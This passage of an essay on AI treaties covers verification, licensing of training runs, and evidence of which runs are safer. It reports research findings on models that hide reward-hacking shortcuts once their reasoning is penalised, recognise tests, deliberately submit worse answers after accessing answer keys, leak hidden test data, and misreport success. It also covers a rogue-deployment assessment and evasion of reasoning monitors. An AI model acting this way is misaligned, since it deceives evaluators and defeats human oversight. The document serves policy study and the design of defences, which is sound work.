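A treaty can also weaken because its words change meaning. On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump announced that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and rejected international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The State Department then told diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use the new term in all communications, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

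In October, American officials tried to get the term "SI" into a joint statement by the International Monetary Fund's steering committee. 金融界's *美国推动全球“AI”改口“SI”，谋求写入国际货币基金组织声明* (2026) reported that if members could not agree, the chair could issue a statement alone or the text could use a neutral phrase. On 17 October the chair did both, issuing a statement that used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead of either "AI" or "SI".

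Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that Trump's executive order of 29 September defines super intelligence as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" already covered. Researchers had been using "super intelligence" for a level of ability that, according to Bello, current systems have not reached. If all AI is super intelligence, governments can no longer use the term to mark the point at which they should start checking more closely.

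The order defines super intelligence so broadly that a treaty using its definition to ban super intelligence would ban spam filters. Negotiators could avoid that by writing their own definition, and a limit set in FLOP would be unaffected. The order's definition would do more harm to Manheim's proposal for a simple shared goal, because governments cannot usefully promise that nobody will build superintelligence until it is safe if one of them says that everybody already has it. The definition can make a treaty harder to write even if Washington did not intend it to.

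The way a threshold is applied can also change while its wording stays the same. Bello cites Anthropic, which had promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met this wording, read very literally, but said the model did not pose the level of risk the wording was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. The new version may describe the danger better, but when a company changes a threshold just after one of its models has reached it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is correcting the wording or weakening its commitment.

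Governments have also loosened their own AI rules. China's final 2023 rules exempted unreleased systems that the draft had covered, and in 2025 the United States revoked the order that had required developers to report their largest training runs.

### Who decides if there is no agreement

None of those thresholds moved because of a treaty. Companies already judge their own runs, with their own revenue at stake, and governments that want to win a race decide how closely to check those runs. Someone who fears that a treaty body would be captured has to compare that outcome with the current arrangement.

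A body that wrongly approved half of all dangerous runs would still stop the other half. To do more harm than good, it would have to make the approved runs more dangerous, for instance by rejecting safer methods that developers might have used, or reassure people so much that they dropped other precautions. Both are possible. According to the critical essay on Plan A, we can't assume that incentives will be better inside an intergovernmental body than between competing companies, and leaving the body's procedures vague only makes bad incentives harder to spot. This is a good reason to design the safeguards before signing the agreement.

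| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the office that licenses training from those that promote AI | Capture by companies or by governments that want growth | The licensing staff still come from the companies |
| Publish each decision with its reasons | Gradual drift, and refusals that nobody can justify | Officials withhold the important parts as secret |
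| Protect whistleblowers | Training for the test, and false reports to inspectors | Few insiders may know what happened |
| Let rivals check each other | Local champions, and governments that exempt themselves | Both sides want the same exemption |
| Set expiry dates for approvals, exemptions and approved methods | Decisions by precedent, and drift that a veto protects | Renewal becomes a formality |

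Separating the promotion of AI from its licensing would be hard, although the United States separated the two for nuclear power in the 1970s. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the profits from AI pay for a dividend to every citizen. Such a government would depend on AI for its budget and its popularity. Moving licensing to a separate agency would not change that, so at least some of the people who could block a run would have to be accountable to someone outside that government.

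Publication would help only if evaluators could report their findings without first having to argue for it. *Total research transparency would be nice* objects that outside evaluators such as METR currently have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public. A treaty could instead require companies to justify each thing they want to keep secret. Whistleblowers would still matter, because a published test result does not show whether the developer trained the model for the test. Kokotajlo lists legal protection for whistleblowers among the steps the United States could take now, without waiting for China.

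The United States and China can't be relied on to check each other when they want the same thing, so the agreement also needs a third party. Friedman recommends outside bodies to settle disputes. Smaller countries might also take part. According to Bello, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could bring states together when an AI model crosses a capability threshold. Countries without a frontier laboratory have less reason to protect one, though they may be easier to pressure.

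Expiry dates could be the best protection against drift, provided they apply to permissions and not to the limits themselves. If the treaty's ban lapsed after ten years, a government that wanted to race could wait for that date, and Forethought's figures suggest how fast the race might be. If an exemption lapsed after one year unless both governments renewed it, either could end it by not renewing it. In the earlier example, China could not undo a lenient habit because the United States would veto the change. If that leniency depended on approvals that had to be renewed, the United States would need China's consent to keep it. Likewise, an old training method would have to meet the same standard of evidence as a new one each time its approval came up for renewal.

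## Can anyone tell in advance which training run is safer?

Officials who approve a training run, or renew an approval, need some indication of what the run will produce. They could look at its size, its training method, test results or measurements taken inside the model. Before training starts, only the size and the planned method are known. Tests and internal measurements require a model, so they have to come from earlier models or from partly trained versions of the new one.

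| Sign | When officials could have it | What it predicts best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Before the run | Roughly how able the model will be | Models of the same size can behave very differently |
| Training method | Before the run, if the developer keeps to the plan | Which habits training will encourage | Small details can reverse the effect |
| Test results | During and after the run | What the model does in situations like the tests | Models can recognise tests |
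| Internal workings | During and after the run | Whether the model is tracking something it doesn't mention | The tools are still unreliable |

### Safer, or safe enough?

A regulator could ask which of two runs is safer, or whether either one is safe enough to allow. The proof-writing model is probably safer than the unreadable agent, but it could still be too dangerous to train, or both could be harmless.

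Comparing the safety of two models is easier than showing that one is safe enough. Researchers can train two copies of a model with one difference between them and see which behaves worse, without knowing how often such models cause disasters. To show that a model is safe enough, they would have to estimate how it will behave in situations nobody has tried, and how much damage it could do there.

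Some treaties would only need to compare training runs with each other. If the United States and China agreed to allow five large runs a year, they could pick the five safest of twenty proposed runs without defining "safe". But they would approve five runs even if all twenty were dangerous, and refuse fifteen even if all twenty were harmless.

A licence requires an answer to the harder question. Regulators could try to avoid it by choosing an existing model that people have used widely for years without serious harm, and requiring every new model to be at least as safe. That might work for a tendency such as dishonesty, but it works less well as abilities grow, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Regulators would also have to keep the same reference model. Suppose they instead compared each model with the last one they approved, and each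 was 5 percent riskier. A test would probably miss so small a difference, but after twenty approvals the risk would be 2.7 times as high.

### What size predicts

FLOP predicts a model's general ability fairly well while developers keep using the same methods, but progress in algorithms steadily weakens the link. During reinforcement learning, the early part of a run may give a better forecast. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven training algorithms, one simple component of the change in the weights accounted for over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning and moved in a straight line during training. The researchers could train for a short time, extend the line and skip much of the remaining work, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance.

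An inspector with early copies of a model could use the same pattern to forecast how well the finished model would reason, and could object before training ended. The forecast would not cover how the model would use that ability.

A toy experiment shows that training runs of the same size can produce very different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a model with 2 billion weights 60 times, each time from the same starting point with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model was asked to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Half the runs used one wording for that request and half used another, so runs with the same wording differed only by chance. Some of the finished models claimed to have humanlike feelings, one talked like a Party loyalist, and another said its answers deserved ten out of ten.

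A model that grades itself can drift much further than one with a fixed grader, so large commercial runs should vary less than these thirty did. But a register that recorded each run's size, data and method would have had identical entries for all thirty.

### When a penalty makes a model look better

The training method is a better guide to behaviour than size is, but officials can easily misread it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google penalised a model for shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program.

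Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

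Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in its first thousand answers, of which it mentioned about 89 and left about 11 unmentioned. If the 26 percent rise in signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, by the end it would have taken 126 per thousand answers, mentioning about 80 and leaving about 46 unmentioned.

The penalised model was taking more shortcuts than when it started and hiding about four times as many. But it mentioned shortcuts much less in its reasoning, so an inspector who judged it by that reasoning would have concluded that training was making it safer. The inspector would also have preferred this run to the one without the penalty, where the model kept mentioning shortcuts.

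*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, had described the same danger. It found that a little pressure on a model's written reasoning could make the model more capable and better behaved, but under too much pressure the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. A regulator therefore cannot simply classify the technique as good or bad, and would have trouble determining how much pressure is too much.

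What a developer does with a warning also matters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion weights with a flawed scoring system and a monitor that made systematic mistakes. When training penalised the answers that the monitor flagged, the models learned to cheat in ways it missed. Discarding the flagged answers did not solve the problem either. Cloud instead let flagged answers change only a separate set of extra weights, then deleted those weights. This reduced or stopped the cheating and kept the improvement on the intended tasks. All three methods involve monitoring for cheating, so a licence form would not distinguish between them if it only required developers to say whether they monitored for it.

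A treaty could forbid developers from scoring a model's written reasoning at all during training. This looks like the most usable rule from the research on methods, because it covers the developer's actions and requires no judgement about how well the model behaves. It would protect evidence but would not in itself make a model safe. It would also need a procedure for accidents. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk, several companies have reported training on their models' reasoning by mistake.

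Even untouched reasoning doesn't always reveal a problem. *why do models task game* describes how DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, misreported its work after making rough calculations that favoured the conclusion that it had succeeded. Its reasoning often contained no plan to deceive anyone, so an inspector looking for one would have found nothing.

### One training run at four stages

A model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does whatever earns a high score, as long as the grader scores what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

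The researchers fine-tuned pairs of model copies on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In each pair, one copy learned from these documents that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and received a programming task that tempted it to break the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

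| Stage of the o3 run | After learning that the grader rewards finishing | After learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy is more honest than the early one when both expect honesty to be rewarded, so an inspector who tested them only under that condition would license the late copy. But if they expected the opposite, the late copy would break its promises more than twice as often as the early one. Ranking the two is therefore meaningless without stating what each model expects its grader to want.

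A second test, in which the models could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The researchers also taught the models that the grader and another authority preferred opposite styles of code, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferred style as the run went on. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

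The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models that tampered with the tests used to score them. In one of the style comparisons, this training raised the grader's average influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, but it comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been different, or the documents may have failed to change what the model expected. Højmark and colleagues warn about the second possibility because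 they had to adjust their own method many times before it worked reliably.

A treaty based on these results could not sensibly cap the amount of reinforcement learning, because equal amounts may have different effects. It could require developers to repeat the experiment during a run and stop if the grader's influence grew sharply. Højmark and colleagues suggest something similar as an early warning for developers. The test would be much better at detecting a problem than at showing that a model is safe, because a large effect would be hard to dismiss. A small effect could mean either that the model was safe or that the experiment had failed, and a developer who wanted a licence would have little reason to find out which.

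### Why varied training may favour pleasing the grader

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL* had already reached the same hypothesis with a toy model.

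A simple calculation shows how two training runs with the same FLOP could favor different strategies. Suppose that training covers 1,000 tasks, and that a strategy becomes 1 percent more common each time it works on a task. Each kind of task has its own trick, which works only on that kind. Guessing what the grader wants works on every task, but it starts out a thousand times rarer than any of the tricks. With two kinds of task, each trick works on 500 tasks and ends up about seven times as common as guessing. With ten kinds, each trick works on only 100 tasks, and guessing ends up nearly eight times as common as any one trick.

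This supports the intuition that the proof-writing model is safer than the general agent, but it would be harder to turn into a limit. A developer limited to 50 training environments could merge several into one, and a single environment with a web browser may offer more variety than a hundred sets of mathematics problems.

Variety can also help, and developers normally broaden a model's training to stop it from relying on a trick that works in only one setting. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training, but results were much weaker with other models. Breadth may therefore spread whatever training rewards, including honesty if the grader can detect it.

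The safety of a training run also depends on the model it starts from. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how some behaviours' early advantages can grow during reinforcement learning. If the model already shows a behaviour often, that behaviour has more chances to earn a reward, which makes it more common still. An inspector would therefore need to know what the model was like before reinforcement learning as well as how the developer planned to train it.

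For now, the research on variety would help officials decide what to ask developers more than it would help them set a limit. Officials could ask for extra evidence when a run combined many kinds of task with a grader whose judgments the model could easily predict. Developers of almost every general-purpose agent would have to provide that evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results seem to be the most direct sign of which run is safer, since testers watch what a model does, but they can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

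Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a model might suspect it was being tested if they simply wrote the grader's preference into the prompt. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and chose the code style that users preferred. A tester who saw only the code would have recorded that the model put its users first.

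Tests of ability have a similar weakness, and can either overstate or understate what a model can do. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate answers that revealed information about the secret tests, which could have made it look more capable than it was. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. A regulator who relied on either score could misclassify the model.

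Developers increasingly use AI auditors, models that question other models and look for bad behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one by having it investigate models with hidden instructions to misbehave. When they rewarded it for worrying findings, it learned to manufacture them. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models without such instructions to keep false alarms low. A small Claude model trained this way matched a much larger one. But earlier research had found that the auditing systems in use largely failed against models hardened to resist them, which is the kind of model a developer with something to hide would submit.

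### What a good test would let through

Suppose developers apply to do 1,000 training runs, and 5 percent of them are dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only about 30 percent of the flagged runs are dangerous (40 of 135), and so are about 1.2 percent of the cleared runs (10 of 865).

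A run that the test clears is less than a quarter as likely to be dangerous as a run picked at random, so regulators who only wanted to favour safer runs would have good reason to use it. Whether a 1.2 percent chance of danger is safe enough depends on what "dangerous" means. It might be tolerable if the typical result was a wave of fraud. If "dangerous" meant losing control of a superintelligence, regulators who cleared 60 runs would have about an even chance of having let at least one such run through.

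They could send the cleared runs to a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors were independent, the second would catch eight of the ten remaining dangerous runs, and about 0.3 percent of the runs that passed both would be dangerous. But if five of the ten involved models that recognised tests and behaved well in all of them, the second test would catch only four. Six would remain, and the share would be about 0.8 percent. A different kind of evidence, such as the training code, would add more than another test of the same kind.

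The 80 percent is also hard to measure, because nobody has a collection of frontier runs known to be dangerous. Researchers instead plant a fault in a model and see whether a test finds it. Højmark and colleagues checked their own method this way, and acknowledge that their planted preferences were probably shallower than ones that form during a long run. A test that finds most planted faults could therefore still miss many real ones.

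Regulators might not notice if the test stopped working, either. If models became better at recognising the test and the share of dangerous runs it caught fell from 80 to 40 percent, it would flag 115 runs instead of 135. The industry would look slightly safer in the regulators' records, even though 30 dangerous runs would get through instead of 10.

### Looking inside the model

Measuring a model's internal activity could help assess models that pass every test. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and try to work out what they represent. Højmark and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic's system cards. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Fable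 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and the difference grew during training.

In the second case, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. The model then behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation had apparently been influencing what it did. Anthropic could not have established this from a behavioural test or from the model's written reasoning.

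A regulator would still have to decide what to do with the number. Awareness of a grader is not harmful in itself, and nobody knows whether 5 percent is a lot. If another developer's model scored 10 percent, it might be worse, or the monitor might work better on it. Measurements from different stages of the same run would be easier to interpret, which again favours comparison over a fixed limit. Developers would also have to keep these measurements out of the training score. Otherwise a model might learn to represent its awareness of the grader in a form that the monitor misses.

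Anthropic itself does not rely heavily on such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), the team's leader, Jack Lindsey, wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on it internally, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. A treaty could reasonably use an alarming measurement as grounds for stopping a run, but it should give much less weight to a reassuring one.

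### What METR asked, and what it could not

METR has tried to combine several of these signs for real companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR about those models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was.

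METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. METR concluded that all three were plausible for a small rogue deployment, but that the agents lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

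The most reassuring part of this conclusion rests on what the agents could not do, and METR did not establish that they would behave well if they were more capable. The conclusion will therefore soon be out of date, and it is little help in judging a training run meant to produce a much more capable model.

METR could ask the companies specific questions, such as whether their models reasoned in internal codes instead of words, which is what makes the imaginary agent unreadable. All four companies answered no to that question. But according to Planned Obsolescence, whose author helped run the exercise, METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The author's friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. A body that licenses training runs would request a detailed description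 of the training first.

The companies also had more control than a licensing body could accept. They could redact or anonymise their information, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving what METR disclosed. METR reported redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. To preserve good relations, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capability, so a government cannot use its report to judge which company's approach is safer.

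A treaty could remove these limits by requiring companies to take part, entitling inspectors to full descriptions of training, and telling them to compare runs. Even then, inspectors might still conclude, as METR did, that a dangerous outcome was "plausible". The treaty would have to specify whether a run may proceed after that finding.

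## Can outsiders check what was trained and how?

METR got most of its information about the four companies' training from the companies themselves. A government would want more than a rival's own account. It could ask for anything from a count of the rival's chips to confirmation that test results came from the right model. More detailed checks generally require giving inspectors more access to the work.

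| Check | Plans that need it |
|---|---|
| 1. Where are the chips? | All of them; Krueger's plan to dismantle AI chips needs little else |
| 2. Are the chips training models or only running them? | Plan A's opening pause |
| 3. How many FLOP did a run use? | MIRI's limits, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's threshold for examination |
| 4. Was the run the one the developer declared? | MIRI's monitored runs, licensing, and Plan A once training resumes |
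| 5. Which data and methods did the run use? | Licensing, MIRI's whitelist and exemptions, and Plan A's bans on particular methods |
| 6. Do the test results belong to this model? | Licensing and capability ceilings |

The first three checks could not distinguish the proof-writing model from the unreadable agent, because both companies are using declared chips to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The fourth check would catch the agent's developer if it had registered its run as a proof-writer. But if it had registered "an advanced reasoning model", which would be true, inspectors would need the fifth check to discover that the training tasks included email and online purchasing, and that the model passed on its reasoning as numbers. They would need the sixth to be sure that any reassuring test results came from the agent and not from a safer model.

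Sorting runs by safety therefore depends on the most detailed checks. A halt can rely mostly on the first three, except where it allows exemptions or monitored runs.

### Three maps of the problem

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors confirm that a country's declared work produced its models and their outputs, and that the models, data and code have the properties the treaty requires. They also confirm that known data centres had no time for undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

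The RAND working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of evidence for these tasks. The first is security features inside the chips. The next two are network taps on the cables and external sensors for things such as power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

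*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on locating chips, ruling out large training runs on known chips, and showing that test results are authentic. These three goals correspond to the first three checks and the last. The paper discusses approval by safety case only briefly, because the science of AI safety is not yet developed enough. It therefore gives the least attention to the checks that would distinguish the proof-writer from the agent.

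In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that countries could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for weapons that use AI, even after those five years. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread a large run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty may have to cover military and intelligence agency computers.

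The three reports agree that verification looks possible and that most of the technology isn't ready. Their conclusions aren't fully independent, since Aaron Scher contributed to two of the reports and Miles Brundage to a different two. The reports also cover different scales of computing. Baker and colleagues consider uses of thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out the small clusters that worry MIRI. Under Harack and colleagues' assumption about scattered training, inspectors would have to visit small data centres too.

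### Finding the chips

Inspectors start with chips because nobody can train a frontier model without them and because they are physical objects, whereas code and data can cross a border undetected. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to use chips for verification: governments can control where chips go, or manufacturers can change how chips work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so their supply is fairly easy to watch. Secret data centres might be harder to spot because a training run could be spread over many sites, none large enough to stand out. In the low-tech version of chip tracking, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections could start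 at once if governments allowed them.

Servers in known places could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Several servers could confirm that a chip was still in the right region without revealing which building it was in. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and the method fails if anyone extracts the key. Manufacturers could build this into new chips or put a second processor beside old ones, but both approaches would need better protection against tampering than chips have now.

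Satellite images and records of electricity use can help find large sites that a country hasn't declared. They show the scale of what a country is building but reveal very little about the computations inside.

Any count will miss some chips, and the number it misses limits how useful the other checks can be. Under Plan A, governments would fail to find about 1.5 percent of the world's chips. A cheat who had all of those and could secretly divert another 0.1 percent of the world's computing power from declared data centres would have 1.6 percent in total. Better inspection that cut the diverted share to 0.01 percent would reduce that total only to 1.51 percent. Governments would then do better to spend their money on looking for the hidden chips.

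### Checking that chips only run models

Plan A's opening pause needs the second check. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as a set of mechanisms to establish that monitored chips are only running permitted models. This is easier than verifying training. A model's weights stay the same while it runs, so inspectors can check one answer without checking the thousands before it. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and chips that work together have to exchange large updates.

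Those exchanges make a simple physical control possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. If the slow link carried 10 megabytes a second, it could easily handle text, but sending a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs such an exchange several times a minute. Engineers could probably impose the limit with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. It would work less well for models that produce video, and it would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication. Little research exists on how far they could reduce communication at frontier scale.

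Inspectors could also require the owner to wipe the chips' memory at intervals, so that hidden training could not build on its earlier progress. To prove the wipe, the owner would fill the memory with specified data and then quickly reproduce randomly chosen parts of it. An owner who kept something else in the memory would not have room for all the data and would soon give a wrong or late answer.

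*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists memory wipes among its projects. From its first trial, the firm estimated that wiping a rack would take about 24 hours and would miss more than 100 terabytes of storage. At that speed, a rack wiped daily could do no other work. But most of the delay comes from the storage drives, and keeping them outside the rack might cut the time to less than an hour.

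Power use offers another clue to what a chip is running. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside the wire to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a graphics processor, the type of chip used for AI. He trained a detector to recognize the chip's current when it was idle or running a model and to flag anything else, so the detector needed no examples of forbidden training.

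The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods in which the chip was training, including periods when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had called such classification "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, so these results are better than it suggested. But a state could try far more than five disguises, and the method depends on an honest initial recording. If the owner secretly trained a model during that recording, the detector could later miss hidden training.

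The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own detector, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips, which Kimpson's experiment did not test.

A cryptographic method would give firmer evidence. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which applies such proofs to language models. The company first publishes a commitment to a model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove that a particular answer came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development and let customers check which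 model they are using.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead of proving an answer as 70 to 95 times. That would be impractical for every answer, but inspectors would need proofs for only a sample. If a proof took 95 times as much computing as the answer itself, proving one randomly chosen answer in 10,000 would add just under 1 percent to the total computing. Each proof covers only its own answer, so inspectors would still need to know that the chips weren't doing something else in the meantime.

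Lui warns against putting most of the money and political effort into inference-only checks. These checks could support a pause, but they cannot help decide which training runs to allow, because an inference-only rule allows none. Plan A starts with such checks, so governments following it might be able to verify a pause but have no equally good way to end it.

### Accounting for every hour

If a data centre is allowed to train models as well as run them, inspectors have to know how much training it did. Its owner could keep a register of every job and the chips each one used. Inspectors would confirm the entries, add up the chip time and work out whether enough was left over for a forbidden run.

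A lower limit requires a more complete register. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations a month. If inspectors can account for 99 percent of those operations, the remaining 1 percent comes to 10²⁴, enough for a run of the size MIRI would ban. To rule out a run of 10²² FLOP, MIRI's threshold for requiring approval, inspectors would have to account for 99.99 percent. Much larger gaps would be acceptable under a treaty that only limited runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, since the unexplained 1 percent would take more than eight years to add up to a forbidden run.

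Chips also spend time waiting for data, so even an honest owner will use well under the maximum number of operations. An owner who claims the chips were waiting 60 percent of the time may be telling the truth or hiding a second job. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did and compare the total with the declared jobs. Engineers would first need a reliable way to predict how fast a job should run and how much power it should draw, which the paper lists as an open problem.

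### Rerunning a sample of the work

A register can add up and still be false. Inspectors could test it by recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, proposes a system that owners could add to existing data centres. Network taps on the cables would calculate a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but cannot be turned back into the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data.

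The inspectors would later choose some of the work at random. The owner would load the code, starting weights and input data for that work into a sealed facility, where computers would check them against the fingerprints and repeat the calculation. If the owner had invented a job afterwards, its data would not match. Cankaya proposes that each side supply computers it trusts and that their results be compared, because the United States and China are unlikely to trust the same chip. The facility would release only an agreed kind of result, such as "match" or "mismatch", to protect the owner's secrets.

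Sampling keeps this affordable. Suppose a developer divides a run into segments and inspectors rerun a randomly chosen 1 percent. Each false segment has a 99 percent chance of escaping, so if *k* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

Rerunning a random 1 percent of a training run's segments has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one false segment if 10 are false, 63 percent if 100 are, and 95 percent if 300 are. For the proof-writing company's run of 10²⁵ FLOP, rerunning 1 percent would take 10²³ FLOP, which a sealed facility with 100 H100s could do in about a month.

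The calculation assumes that the developer commits to every segment before the inspectors choose which to check, and cannot predict their choice. It also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun did so only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 false segments would drop from 95 to 78 percent. Sampling declared work cannot reveal work the developer never declared, so recomputation also needs taps or sensors to show that the declaration is complete.

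Smaller segments reduce how much training a developer can hide. If the 10²⁵ FLOP run has 100,000 segments, each contains 10²⁰ FLOP, and the 300 false ones add up to 3 × 10²² FLOP. A developer could therefore hide three times the amount of training that needs approval under MIRI's draft and still have a 5 percent chance of escaping detection. With a million segments, 300 false ones would contain only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the developer would have to record more information about where each segment starts.

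### Why training is harder to rerun

Repeating a training run can give a different result even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips perform huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

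Developers can fix the order, but doing so slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it slowed a training job on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Running a finished model reproducibly is easier, and some developers already do it. Training is harder because the data pipeline, the links between chips and every piece of specialised code must also work reproducibly. Updating one component can stop the whole system's results from matching. Engineers disagree about how much of a burden this would be across an entire industry.

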